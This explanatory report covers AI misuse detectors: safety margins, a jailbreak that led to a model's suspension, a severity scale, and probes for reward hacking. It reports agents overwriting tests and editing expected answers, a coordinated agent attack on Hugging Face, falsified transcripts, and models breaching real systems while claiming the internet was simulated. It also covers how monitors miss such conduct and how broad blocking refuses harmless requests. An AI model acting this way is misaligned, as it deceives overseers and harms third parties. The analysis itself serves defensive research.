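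This rule is much easier for a detector to apply than one based on the abilities of other models, because the form of the code is visible in the conversation. But it is a rough substitute for intent, since attackers can read open-source code as easily as defenders can. thezvi observed in *Claude Opus 5* that the rule favours people who share only compiled binaries. The security company NeuralTrust reports that Opus 5 uses the same two-stage design as Fable 5. Opus 5.5 was later the first Opus model that Anthropic launched with safeguards similar to those on Fable 5.1.

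### The safety margin

Anthropic deliberately sets its detectors to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this range of requests the safety margin, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the margin was much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

In a simple model of the trade-off, a detector's raw scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 3 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones. The table shows the results for two thresholds, first with plain harmful requests and then with a jailbreak that lowers their scores by 1.

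| Threshold | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests missed | Harmful requests missed with the jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (small margin) | 2.3% | 16% | 50% |
| 1 (large margin) | 16% | 2.3% | 16% |

The larger margin blocks seven times as many harmless requests, but it misses far fewer harmful ones. It also means a jailbreak has to lower the scores by twice as much before half of the harmful requests get through. A jailbreak that lowers scores by much more than this would get most harmful requests past either threshold.

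The numbers are invented, and Anthropic does not publish the real error rates. The company can also widen the margin without changing the threshold, by labelling more kinds of borderline request as harmful in the training data. This lets it choose which topics to block, whereas lowering the threshold blocks whichever harmless requests score highest.

Anthropic uses the margin to distinguish three levels of jailbreak. A minor jailbreak gets answers only to requests inside the margin, or sometimes to ambiguous ones. A narrow harmful jailbreak gets the model to do one specific dangerous thing, and a universal jailbreak gets it to do a whole class of them. The company expects many minor jailbreaks and says they rarely matter. However, someone outside the company who gets past a block can't directly tell whether it protected against a serious danger or was only a precaution, a distinction that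 became important three days after Fable 5's release.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Researchers at Amazon bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of their report and on 12 June imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order barred foreign nationals inside or outside the United States from using either model. As Tom's Hardware notes, this included Anthropic employees who were not US citizens. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone.

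Anthropic and the government in effect disagreed about how much the finding mattered. Anthropic tested other models on the same vulnerabilities and reports that many less capable ones, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could also identify them. Every model it tested, including its smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. It concluded that the technique gave access only to routine defensive work inside the safety margin, and to none of the abilities that set Fable 5 apart.

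If those comparisons are right, the harm from these answers was small. But the comparisons don't rule out that a technique that works on easy vulnerabilities might also work on difficult ones. Testing that would require applying the same technique to tasks that only Fable 5 or Mythos 5 can do and counting how often the detectors stop it. Anthropic's post describes its comparison with other models in more detail than any test of this kind.

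Anthropic worked with the government on an improved classifier aimed at the reported behaviour. The government allowed a group of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* describes the new limits as a response to the government's concerns.

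According to Anthropic, the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic does not say in the post how many cases it tested or whether the change affected the probe, the language model behind it, or both. The figure also covers only one technique, so it doesn't show how well the system would resist a new one.

Even for that technique, a small failure rate can matter if an attacker is able to keep trying. If 1% of attempts succeeded independently, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be

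1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, because a detector that blocks one wording will usually block similar ones. Anthropic could also suspend an account after repeated flags, and it says the answers that still get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker. But the 99% figure doesn't measure these separate protections.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models, examined both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed the safeguards were extraordinarily strong. If they meant the old version too, the suspension can't have been based on a technical finding that the safeguards were generally weak. A single reported bypass was enough to prompt the suspension, and the two sides had no agreed way to judge how serious the bypass was.

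The repair also made the model less convenient for programmers and other customers. Anthropic says the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, which its own list classes as benign, but it doesn't say how much more often. The government had intervened after a missed detection, so the company had a strong reason to accept more false alarms.

### Grading the severity of a jailbreak

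To make such disputes easier to settle, Anthropic began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0, which is informational only, to CJS-4, which is critical. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below it. Assessors score a jailbreak on four points and add the scores:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available.
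- Breadth is the number of different targets or kinds of attack for which the same technique works.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could learn or find the technique.

If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak gets CJS-0 regardless of the other three points. Otherwise, the total determines a minimum level. Assessors can't lower this level, but they can raise it, for example if the jailbreak has revealed a severe new vulnerability or if a fix is unlikely soon.

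Adding the scores makes sense if each one works like a logarithm, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities. A jailbreak that is twice as useful and works on twice as many targets could then do roughly four times the damage. The special rule for zero capability gain also makes sense on this reading, because a technique that gives attackers nothing new adds no danger however many people know about it.

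Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a serious vulnerability in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that discovered it then would have received a high capability score, because no other tool could find it. A model that finds it today would score zero, because every security scanner already detects it and the same discovery gives an attacker no added benefit.

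By this rule, the Amazon finding would probably be rated CJS-0 if Anthropic was right about what other models could do, which would have supported the company's side of the dispute. That doesn't make the rule wrong, but the rating depends on which tools are used for comparison. These include Anthropic's own earlier models, so each release by the company or a competitor can lower the severity rating of the next jailbreak. A scale that measures only the increase over existing tools may miss a danger that grows in small steps.

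Capability gain is also the hardest of the four to measure quickly. Assessors have to run the same task on other models and judge whether the results are equivalent, but a government may have to decide within days. Anthropic calls the scale an early draft and has asked for criticism. It also opened a programme on HackerOne, where security researchers report flaws to companies, to collect possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. It promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to share significant jailbreaks when it finds them.

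### The broad block on biology

Anthropic was even more cautious about biology, and blocked almost every biology question at launch. An exercise described in the system card helps explain why. Six teams, each with a biologist and an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a way to protect rice from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist did better than all three teams with one.

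Graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. Six teams are too few for a precise comparison, and their task was defensive. But the result suggested that the model could replace some scarce expertise, and so might also help someone develop a weapon. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 remained below its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models.

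Biology has the same kind of dual-use problem as cybersecurity. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed after isolating the parts of snake venom that make blood pressure collapse. A detector that blocked all work on toxic compounds would have blocked this research. The company says building a more precise classifier before launch would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months for everyone, including the many users who never ask about biology.

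The August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests, mainly helping students, doctors and people with everyday health questions. This is a large improvement in convenience, but the false positive rate may not have fallen by the same proportion, because some of the original fallbacks were correct and the figure doesn't show how many of the remaining ones are.

It also doesn't measure how many harmful requests the classifier misses. Anthropic reports checking that the retrained classifier still generally responds to harmful and dual-use research questions, but gives no rate. Simply raising the threshold would have increased the misses, but Anthropic rewrote the rules and retrained the classifier, so the update may not have. Confirming this would require comparing both error rates before and after the update.

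The update helped professional biologists less, because much of their work remained blocked. Anthropic has introduced a Life Sciences Verification Program that gives approved professionals access to several Claude models with more permissive safeguards. As in cybersecurity, the program uses information about the user to resolve cases that can't be resolved from the text of a request alone.

### Friction, verification and privacy

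Thezvi estimates that Fable 5's cyber, biology and AI-development safeguards fired on something like 5% of a user's natural queries. This informal figure combines three areas, but it is about 100 times the 0.05% of traffic that Anthropic's weapons cascade flagged in its shadow deployment. The comparison shows how much the choice of what to block affects users, even when the detectors share a design.

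The same blogger still defends the release, arguing that without such broad safeguards Anthropic would probably not have released Fable 5 at all, and its users would have had Opus for every query instead of just 5%. The blogger thinks the company should reduce that share to 1% and then 0.1%, but was right to start by avoiding missed attacks. Anthropic has given its critics a similar answer, saying it expected the false alarms to frustrate people and accepted them so that it could release the model's other abilities sooner.

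That reply is less satisfactory for security researchers, because most of their ordinary work falls within the blocked categories. Anthropic directs them to the Cyber Verification Program, and the Fable 5 system card recommended Opus 4.8 with verified access for dual-use work. So at launch, verification let most defenders use a weaker model for this work, while a few partners had Mythos 5. An attacker who found a serious jailbreak of Fable 5 might briefly have had a better tool than a verified defender had.

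Verification also works only for people who arrange it before they need it. Thezvi criticises Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for apparently relying on the ordinary commercial version of Claude to respond to a security incident. An organisation responding to a break-in may send attack code to the model and ask what it does, which a detector could misclassify as an attempt to write such code. Anthropic's list puts incident response and malware analysis in the benign category, but the safety margin makes some such errors likely.

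Monitoring can also reduce users' privacy. Thezvi reports that Anthropic required users of Fable 5 to accept a 30-day data retention policy. A probe doesn't need stored conversations, because it computes its score while the model is writing and can then discard the activations. Storing them helps with other parts of enforcement, such as investigating a flag, retraining a detector on missed attacks or finding one person's requests across many sessions. But it also requires harmless users to trust the company with confidential code and medical questions for a month.

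Thezvi says people who object can keep using Opus 4.8 on its previous terms. This is an option for someone who doesn't need the strongest model, but it will be less useful if Anthropic extends the same conditions to its other models, as it has already begun to do with the safeguards.

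## Probes for reward hacking by AI agents

The detectors on released Claude models look for harm that a user is trying to cause. An agent can also do harm when the user has asked for nothing wrong. A common cause is reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task as intended. Developers train agents by having them attempt a task many times, automatically scoring each attempt, and reinforcing the behaviour that scores well. If a shortcut scores as well as an honest solution, training reinforces the shortcut too.

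Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that probes can detect a pattern in a model's activations that accompanies reward hacking. Goodfire sells interpretability software, so it would benefit if developers relied on such probes.

### An agent that changes a test

In *Steering RL Training*, researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on programming problems and rewarded it for correct solutions. The model could also get the reward by overwriting run_tests(), the function that checked its work. In every run the researchers observed, it learned to do this within about 100 training steps, without being told to.

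The same thing can happen in ordinary work. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a function that should return the median of a list. For the list 1, 2, 3, 4, the function returns 3 instead of 2.5, so its test fails.

| Step | What the agent does | How it looks on its own |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the function and its test | Normal |
| 2 | Runs the test, which fails | Normal |
| 3 | Rewrites the function, but the test still fails | Normal |
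| 4 | Opens the test file again | Normal debugging |
| 5 | Changes the expected answer from 2.5 to 3 | Depends on the request |
| 6 | Runs the test, which passes | Normal |
| 7 | Reports that all tests pass | True, but misleading |

Step 5 is the hack. But if the programmer had explained that the company now uses the upper of the two middle values, 3 would be the right answer and the same edit would be correct. The agent could write identical words at step 5 in both cases, so a detector has to use the programmer's instructions from much earlier in the conversation to tell them apart. A request for ransomware, by contrast, is prohibited whatever else the conversation contains.

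The right response to an alarm is also different. It makes more sense to block the edit and tell the programmer that the function still fails than to refuse the request or suspend the account, which would punish a programmer who did nothing wrong.

Long tasks also multiply false alarms. If a probe wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless steps, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a run of n steps is

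1 − 0.999ⁿ

This comes to 26% for 300 steps and 85% for 1,900. Real errors tend to cluster, so the true figures would be lower. A developer could require several flagged steps in a row before acting, but the median example contains only one step that matters.

### What Goodfire found

Goodfire tested three of the most capable open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common benchmarks for agents. It found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of rollouts (complete attempts at a task).

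Those rates depend heavily on what counts as a hack. Goodfire's examples include copying a solution from memory after being told to solve the problem independently, which clearly breaks the instructions. They also include recognising an evaluation and reasoning about hidden tests, which a careful programmer might do without cheating. *Breaking Bad* (2026), a later paper on the causes of reward hacking, notes that Goodfire's study used honeypots, opportunities to cheat that researchers deliberately place in a task. Honeypots make labelling easier because an agent that uses one has clearly taken the shortcut.

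To find the internal signal, Goodfire used the same kind of subtraction as the sleeper-agent probe, but with averages over simple synthetic examples of code in place of single texts:

w = mean(x with the property) − mean(x without it)

Averaging over many examples cancels out details that vary within each group, such as the programming language, so w mostly reflects consistent differences between the groups. If one of those differences is irrelevant, averaging does not remove it.

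Goodfire tested whether the direction captures more than a coding pattern by searching internet text for the passages that activated it most strongly. One described manufacturers designing computers to be fast only when someone runs the speed test. Another described an image-translation program that hid information it would need later. Neither passage resembles the training examples, so the direction seems to capture something more general.

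However, both passages describe cheating, and the model was not cheating when it read them. The same direction might also activate when an agent reviews a colleague's rigged test, or considers a shortcut and rejects it. Deception probes have the same weakness. These examples are not enough to support the title's claim that models "know" they are reward hacking.

Goodfire says in its summary that the probes detect the signal "quite effectively", generalise well beyond their training data and catch hacks that a language model misses when it reads the agent's written reasoning. The summary gives no detection rate, false positive rate or measured cost. A probe could catch some hacks that the language model misses and still catch far fewer overall, so a fair comparison would need both detectors at the same false positive rate. Goodfire also argues that having a second language model judge every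 output is slow and prohibitively expensive. This is consistent with earlier estimates that probes need little computation, but it isn't evidence that they are accurate.

Even a mediocre probe could be useful if reward hacking is as common as Goodfire reports. Suppose a probe catches 60% of hacks and wrongly flags 5% of runs without a hack. If half of all runs contain a hack, 92% of the probe's alarms are correct. A weapons detector with the same error rates would produce almost entirely false alarms, because requests for help with weapons are rare.

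Goodfire suggests using the probes to pause runs in progress and to find faulty training environments, which are the tasks and scoring programs an agent trains on. The second use asks less of the probe, because a developer needs only the overall rate of hacking in each environment. If the probe flags a share f of the runs, the estimated true rate is

(f − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)

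With the error rates above, an environment with 30% of its runs flagged would have a true hacking rate of about 45%, and one with 8% flagged would have a rate of about 5%. The developer would know which environment to repair first without knowing which individual runs were hacks. These estimates assume that the probe's error rates are similar in both environments.

### Related work by other researchers

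*Breaking Bad*, like Goodfire, finds that probes catch hacks that text monitors miss, but it uses different probes. It studies an internal state that precedes the hack and is associated with a task going badly, and it builds its detector without any examples of hacking. It then adds that state to the model's activations to test whether the state causes hacking.

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) also studies warning signs that appear before a model hacks its reward. Its probes track whether the model distinguishes a correct solution from one that will merely score well, and whether it is reasoning about an exploit. They use the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model writes its answer, so they can't rely on recognising a hack in the answer itself. Both papers make it more plausible that activations contain information about reward hacking,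 but neither replicates Goodfire's results on large models.

### The July attack on Hugging Face

Goodfire presents its work as a response to the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. At the time, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents communicated through an unsanctioned message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked so they could fool it.

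Impossible tasks contributed heavily to the cheating. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Checking which tasks had solutions would have removed much of the incentive to cheat, without a detector.

The behaviour had also appeared in training. One agent had to recreate a software library that it could query but not read. It found a flaw that gave it access to the original program, copied the program exactly and received the reward. OpenAI's later review found that such cheating had increased over the training runs that led to the incident. A detector running only on finished products, or only during the final test, would have started too late to prevent agents from learning to cheat.

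Anthropic has tested the link between cheating in training and attacks like this one. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a model that Anthropic deliberately trained on 80 environments that allowed reward hacking. Anthropic later reported that, in a simplified simulation of the attack, this model attacked Hugging Face in 38% of runs, while eight production models never did. The simulation made the necessary exploits easy, so it measured willingness to attack more than skill.

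It is not known whether OpenAI was running activation probes on the agents. Its report describes searching written reasoning, actions and final outputs after the event, and OpenAI says it is now using significantly more computation to monitor models' reasoning. Some warnings arrived in time. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team saw models reaching the open internet in late May, and that a further alert in June did not stop the evaluation.

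A text monitor might have been enough in this case. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had shown in 2025 that one language model could catch reward hacking by another by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts. This often worked far better than checking only actions and outputs. OpenAI says the agents in the July incident reasoned very explicitly about trying to deceive the scorer. Its existing automatic review system flagged many of the dangerous actions when OpenAI ran it on saved transcripts from the attack.

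Goodfire counters that agents can tamper with transcripts. METR found that agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. A probe that scores activations as the model runs doesn't depend on a saved transcript, but neither does a text monitor that reads each token as the model produces it. The stronger argument for probes is that a model may leave some of its reasoning out of the text, or write reasoning that misleads the reader.

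### Anthropic's four breaches

One incident at Anthropic illustrates misleading reasoning. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic found a fourth incident in August. In all four, a model was told that the security exercise it was solving had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

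Anthropic had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for these evaluations, as is standard when measuring how well a model can attack. It learned of the breaches only by scanning old transcripts. The first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the fourth incident. A later one covered roughly 481 million, using a simple search for signs of internet access to select 9.2 million for Claude to review. This is also a cascade, with a text search in place of a probe. But a detector could have prevented harm only by acting during the runs, each of which involved 10 to 34 hours of active work.

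Claude Fable 5's safeguards include a probe. After the incidents, Anthropic replayed three of them through this model's cyber classifiers and two newer sets of classifiers. All three sets triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described an attack exercise. When Anthropic scored only the models' actions, the probes flagged more than 40% of turns in every transcript.

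The probes flagged many turns before the models had reached the internet, when the models were still doing the exercise as intended, so these results don't mean that the probes distinguished the breaches from permitted work. Since a single flag can end a session, the safeguards would have stopped the evaluation almost at once, which is why Anthropic doesn't use them there. As with the edited test, the detector would have needed information about what the model was allowed to do, which here was to attack the practice target but not a real company.

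Anthropic also replayed the transcripts through a language model that monitors written reasoning. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. In its reasoning, it repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. Because the monitor accepted this description, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and gave the monitor only the actions and their results, the rate rose to about 50%, a large improvement that required no access to activations.

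Anthropic examined the model's activations for signs that it doubted its own explanation, using natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into English descriptions. Of 234 actions where Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated, 44 had descriptions indicating that the environment was real. Anthropic treats this as only weak evidence, because the descriptions can contain invented details.

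A probe for cheating might still have missed some of these incidents. When Anthropic questioned Claude Opus 4.7 at points during its attack on a real company, the model answered 75% of the time that it was authorised to access the system. If its activations represented the attack as a legitimate part of the exercise, a probe built from examples of cheating would have had little to detect. Anthropic's assessment doesn't report any test of a reward-hacking probe on the transcripts.

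Since the incidents, Anthropic has built a classifier to detect attempts to escape a test environment and unexpected internet access. It blocks such actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic says the classifier reliably catches the behaviour in the incidents, although the company built it after learning what to look for. In its description, Anthropic does not say whether the classifier reads activations or text.

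### Probe scores as a training signal

A developer can also use a probe during training, by reducing the model's reward whenever the probe detects a hack. Researchers worry that a model trained against a detector may learn to evade it and keep misbehaving. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested how serious this problem is and what reduces it. They trained Qwen3-4B on three tasks, repeating each experiment ten times with the data in a different order.

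On the programming task, simple penalties failed to stop most runs from learning to overwrite the tests, whether the penalties came from a probe or from a language model acting as a judge. Wong and colleagues also simulated detectors that made the same number of mistakes, but at random, and some of these worked well. A simulated detector that was right only 70% of the time matched or outperformed the real ones, even though the real ones had been at least as accurate before training. They conclude that robustness may matter more than initial accuracy.

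The rewards help explain why random errors are less harmful. A solution earned 0.5 points if the code compiled and another 3 if it passed the tests. The study's figures are consistent with a deduction of 3 points for each flag. If the detector is right about a share *a* of both hacks and honest attempts, and a share *s* of honest attempts succeed, the average rewards are

hacking: 3.5 − 3a

honest work: 0.5 + 3s − 3(1 − a)

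With a 90% accurate detector and a 35% success rate, hacking earns 0.8 on average and honest work earns 1.25. In general, honest work pays better when

s > 2(1 − a)

With a 90% accurate detector, honest attempts therefore earn more reward on average than hacking if the model can solve more than 20% of the problems. That threshold rises to 60% with a 70% accurate detector. This also fits the study's finding that including easier problems reduced hacking. The calculation is only a guide, since the 70% detector did better in practice than the formula suggests. It also assumes that the detector's accuracy stays constant. If a real probe consistently misses one kind of hack, that kind keeps its full reward of 3.5, and training favours it.

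Better training data can help. Wong and colleagues trained their first probe only on data from other settings, then trained another on hacks from three earlier runs of the same programming task. When they repeated those three runs with the new probe, there was no hacking, and the probe also suppressed hacking in seven new runs. In the new runs, however, its scores drifted about as much as the first probe's had, which suggests it was becoming less reliable, although the final rate of hacking did not show this.

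The developer can also change what happens after the detector flags an attempt. Screening, one of the methods in *Steering RL Training*, discards flagged attempts, so the model is neither rewarded nor penalised for them. Wong and colleagues found that interventions that give the model more information about the detector generally suppress hacking more strongly, but models also learn to evade them more often. They applied their findings to a medical chat task and a biography-writing task, and in some cases reduced hacking to its level before training.

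In earlier work on reducing false statements, Goodfire instead ran the probe on a frozen copy of the model, which processed the text that the model in training had written. Training could not alter the frozen copy's activations, and Goodfire says this prevented the model from learning to evade its monitors. But running the copy takes extra computation, and because the copy receives only the text, the probe cannot detect anything that exists only in the activations of the model being trained.

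Anthropic mostly tries to fix the training environments. In February 2026 it discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking, then changed the environments responsible. During a month-long freeze in April, it flagged over 10% of its training environments for problems including reward hacking and broken tasks, and reinstated them only after repairs. Using detection this way removes the opportunity to cheat, so the model gets much less practice at evading the detector. The approach still depends on people believing the alarms, and Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct ones as false positives. The company has since added a version of its escape classifier to its riskier training environments, and it modified this version so that training doesn't encourage the model to evade it.

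Goodfire tested probe penalties again in November. Booth's *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* describes the experiment, in which models solved maths puzzles with access to a file of answers they had been told not to open. Ordinary training taught them to look almost every time, and Goodfire says that adding signals from a probe to the reward sharply reduced this cheating. The models were about 1/300th the size of the most advanced systems. Thomas Fel, who co-wrote both this paper and the September study, expects larger models to represent concepts more cleanly, which would make cheating easier for a probe to detect. But a larger model may also find more ways to satisfy the probe without doing the task honestly, and the experiment was too small to show which effect would be stronger.

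## Sparse autoencoders against plain probes, and what interpretability contributed

Most deployed detectors of this type are plain probes, which compute a score directly from the numbers in an activation. They can be accurate, but nobody can tell from a plain probe's weights what it responds to, because a single number in an activation rarely means much. Some researchers hoped to make detectors more reliable and readable by first using a sparse autoencoder to translate activations into recognisable concepts. Their results are also relevant to a dispute about how much interpretability, the study of how networks work internally, contributed to the probes that companies now use.

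### From activations to features

A sparse autoencoder converts an activation x into a much longer list of numbers, z, called features, and then tries to rebuild the activation from them. Leaving out constant offsets, the two steps are

z = TopK(E·x)

x̂ = D·z

Training adjusts E and D, which are tables of weights, to bring the rebuilt activation x̂ as close as possible to x. TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero, so only a few features are active for any token. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, Tillman and Mossing trained an autoencoder with about 512,000 features, of which 64 were active at a time. Researchers hope this restriction makes each feature stand for one concept. Because nobody chooses the concepts in advance, researchers work out what a feature represents by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

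To build a detector, Tillman and Mossing took the highest value each feature reached in a text, a method called max pooling. They kept the 1,000 features whose averages differed most between texts with and without the property, and trained a logistic regression on those. The table shows how a detector with three invented features works on a film script in which one character threatens to shoot another.

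| Feature | Highest value in the text | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Threat to a person | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Fiction | 5 | −1 | −5 |
| Constant offset | | | −2 |

The total is −0.5, which gives a probability of 0.38. Without the fiction feature, the total would be 4.5 and the probability 0.99. A reviewer can see that the text passed because of its fictional setting, and can decide whether that is sensible or gives attackers an easy way to avoid detection.

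Researchers also expected probes on autoencoder features to generalise better than plain probes. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind explained why in March 2025. A probe can learn spurious correlations, which are patterns that predict the label only in the training data. A plain probe has many chances to pick these up because it can combine thousands of numbers in any way that fits that data. If harmful intent is a simple combination of a few concepts, such as danger and violence, a probe limited to a few features should find those concepts and ignore the rest.

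### Early promise at Anthropic

In 2024, Anthropic compared feature-based detectors with plain probes on prompts about biological weapons. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues describe the work as preliminary in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*. They trained both kinds of detector on synthetic prompts. In a test on Claude 3 Sonnet with a million features, the feature-based detector did best on synthetic test prompts, while the plain probe did slightly better on a separate set labelled "human".

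The feature-based detector outperformed the plain probe most clearly when the researchers translated the prompts into other languages or encoded them. Its AUROC was then 0.96, compared with 0.90 for the probe.

The features also exposed a fault in the training data. One feature that strongly lowered the harm score responded to a style of formatting instruction. Such instructions have nothing to do with weapons, but they appeared mostly in the harmless synthetic prompts. The plain probe had learned the same shortcut, since text that activated this feature misled both detectors. Searching through the plain probe's largest weights did not reveal the problem.

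Bricken and colleagues also trained a detector on only the part of each activation that the autoencoder's features had failed to reconstruct. It performed about as well as the other detectors, which suggested that the autoencoder was leaving out information useful for detection. They did not investigate why it performed so well, and still considered a plain probe the better choice where accuracy mattered most.

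### A test on 113 datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader comparison, training probes on activations from Gemma 2 9B for 113 yes-or-no tasks, from recognising front-page headlines to judging grammar. For each task, they used validation data to choose the best of several ordinary methods, then checked whether the test result improved when the options also included probes trained on autoencoder features. This prevents researchers from trying many autoencoders and reporting whichever happened to do best on the test data.

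With plenty of training data, the procedure chose a feature-based probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. The researchers then tested conditions in which they expected features to help: as few as two training examples, very uneven classes, or deliberately wrong labels. Features did not improve average performance in any of these conditions.

On eight tasks where the test data differed from the training data, feature-based probes often generalised worse than plain ones. In one task, a single feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the prompts into French, because the feature was not active on the French phrase. Bricken and colleagues had found that feature-based probes generalised better than plain ones to translated prompts, so the benefit seems to depend on the particular features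 and task. Readable descriptions of features can also be incomplete. This feature's automatic description, "mentions of living rooms", didn't indicate that it works only in English.

Pooling explains some of the disagreement between the two studies. When Kantamneni and colleagues used features from the last token only, feature-based probes beat the ordinary methods on 2.2% of datasets. With max pooling over the whole text, feature-based probes won on 19.6% of a sample of 60 datasets, but the plain probes in that comparison still used only the last token. When the comparison also included an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, feature-based probes won on 8.7%.

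Bricken and colleagues had applied max pooling to both kinds of detector. Max pooling suits autoencoder features, because the highest value of a "weapons" feature shows whether weapons came up at all. It tells us little about the raw activations a plain probe reads, which have no such meaning individually, and Tillman and Mossing found that max pooling made plain probes worse. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the lead researchers on the 113-dataset study recall that they had wanted autoencoders to do better, but promising results kept disappearing once they built a strong alternative.

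Features again helped the researchers find faults in data. One feature led them to suspect wrong labels in a well-known grammar dataset, and a majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels checked. Another showed that AI-written texts in a different dataset were more likely than human ones to end with a full stop. Plain probes could reveal both faults too. For the full stops, the researchers ran the probe over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text and found that it scored punctuation highest.

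Features kept one advantage in the grammar task. On the mislabelled sentences, a detector using a single feature was more accurate than a plain probe trained on the same faulty labels. A detector with only one input is probably less able to learn labelling mistakes.

### Google DeepMind's test on harmful intent

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues chose a task closer to misuse detection. They trained probes on about 4,000 prompts to Gemma 2 9B. Some were harmful requests inside jailbreaks, and some were harmless prompts that contained alarming text, for example with an instruction only to count the words in it. The final test used datasets and jailbreaks that had not appeared in training.

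The plain probe had an AUROC of about 0.999 on this final test. No single feature could properly separate even the training examples. Probes with five or more features came close to the plain probe on familiar data but did clearly worse on the new data, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

The plain probe was already almost perfect, so this test could show only that sparse autoencoder features were unnecessary or worse. The training set may have contributed a lot to the probe's high score. Tsatsos' plain probes were trained on far fewer prompts and did much worse on OR-Bench, which also supplied part of Google DeepMind's test data.

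The team found one cause of the gap by training plain probes on activations the autoencoder had rebuilt. This lowered the score by less than 0.003 on familiar data but by 0.04 to 0.05 on new data, so the autoencoder was discarding information that helps a probe generalise. Another possible cause is that harmful intent isn't a simple combination of concepts, because it depends on the labellers' judgement. The team couldn't tell from this experiment how much each cause contributed.

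Later work makes the first explanation more plausible. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial data from features they had chosen, so they knew which features a sparse autoencoder should find. Sparse autoencoders recovered only 9% of them. The figure may be different for real language models, and nobody knows what their true features are or whether they have any.

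Before the main test, the autoencoder helped Smith and colleagues find a flaw in their data. One of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, because all the questions were in the harmless set. The team corrected this and other formatting differences before training the probes, so the autoencoder contributed something to the plain probe's excellent score. Google DeepMind's team still concluded that autoencoders were unlikely to transform the field, and gave research on them a lower priority.

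### OpenAI's comparison and its disclosed monitors

Tillman and Mossing's results were more favourable to features. They tested detectors for harassment and violence on 2,610 expert-labelled passages, and also tested detectors for false answers to factual questions and for the sentiment of film reviews. With enough training data, max-pooled features usually beat a plain probe on the last token. Film reviews were an exception, probably because the last token already contained most of the relevant information.

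The researchers also tested how well the harassment and violence detectors generalised from English to other languages and from one format to another. Features made generalisation worse in two of the four comparisons. Their main plain probe used only the last token, so an attention probe might have removed some of the advantage that features had elsewhere, as it did for Kantamneni and colleagues.

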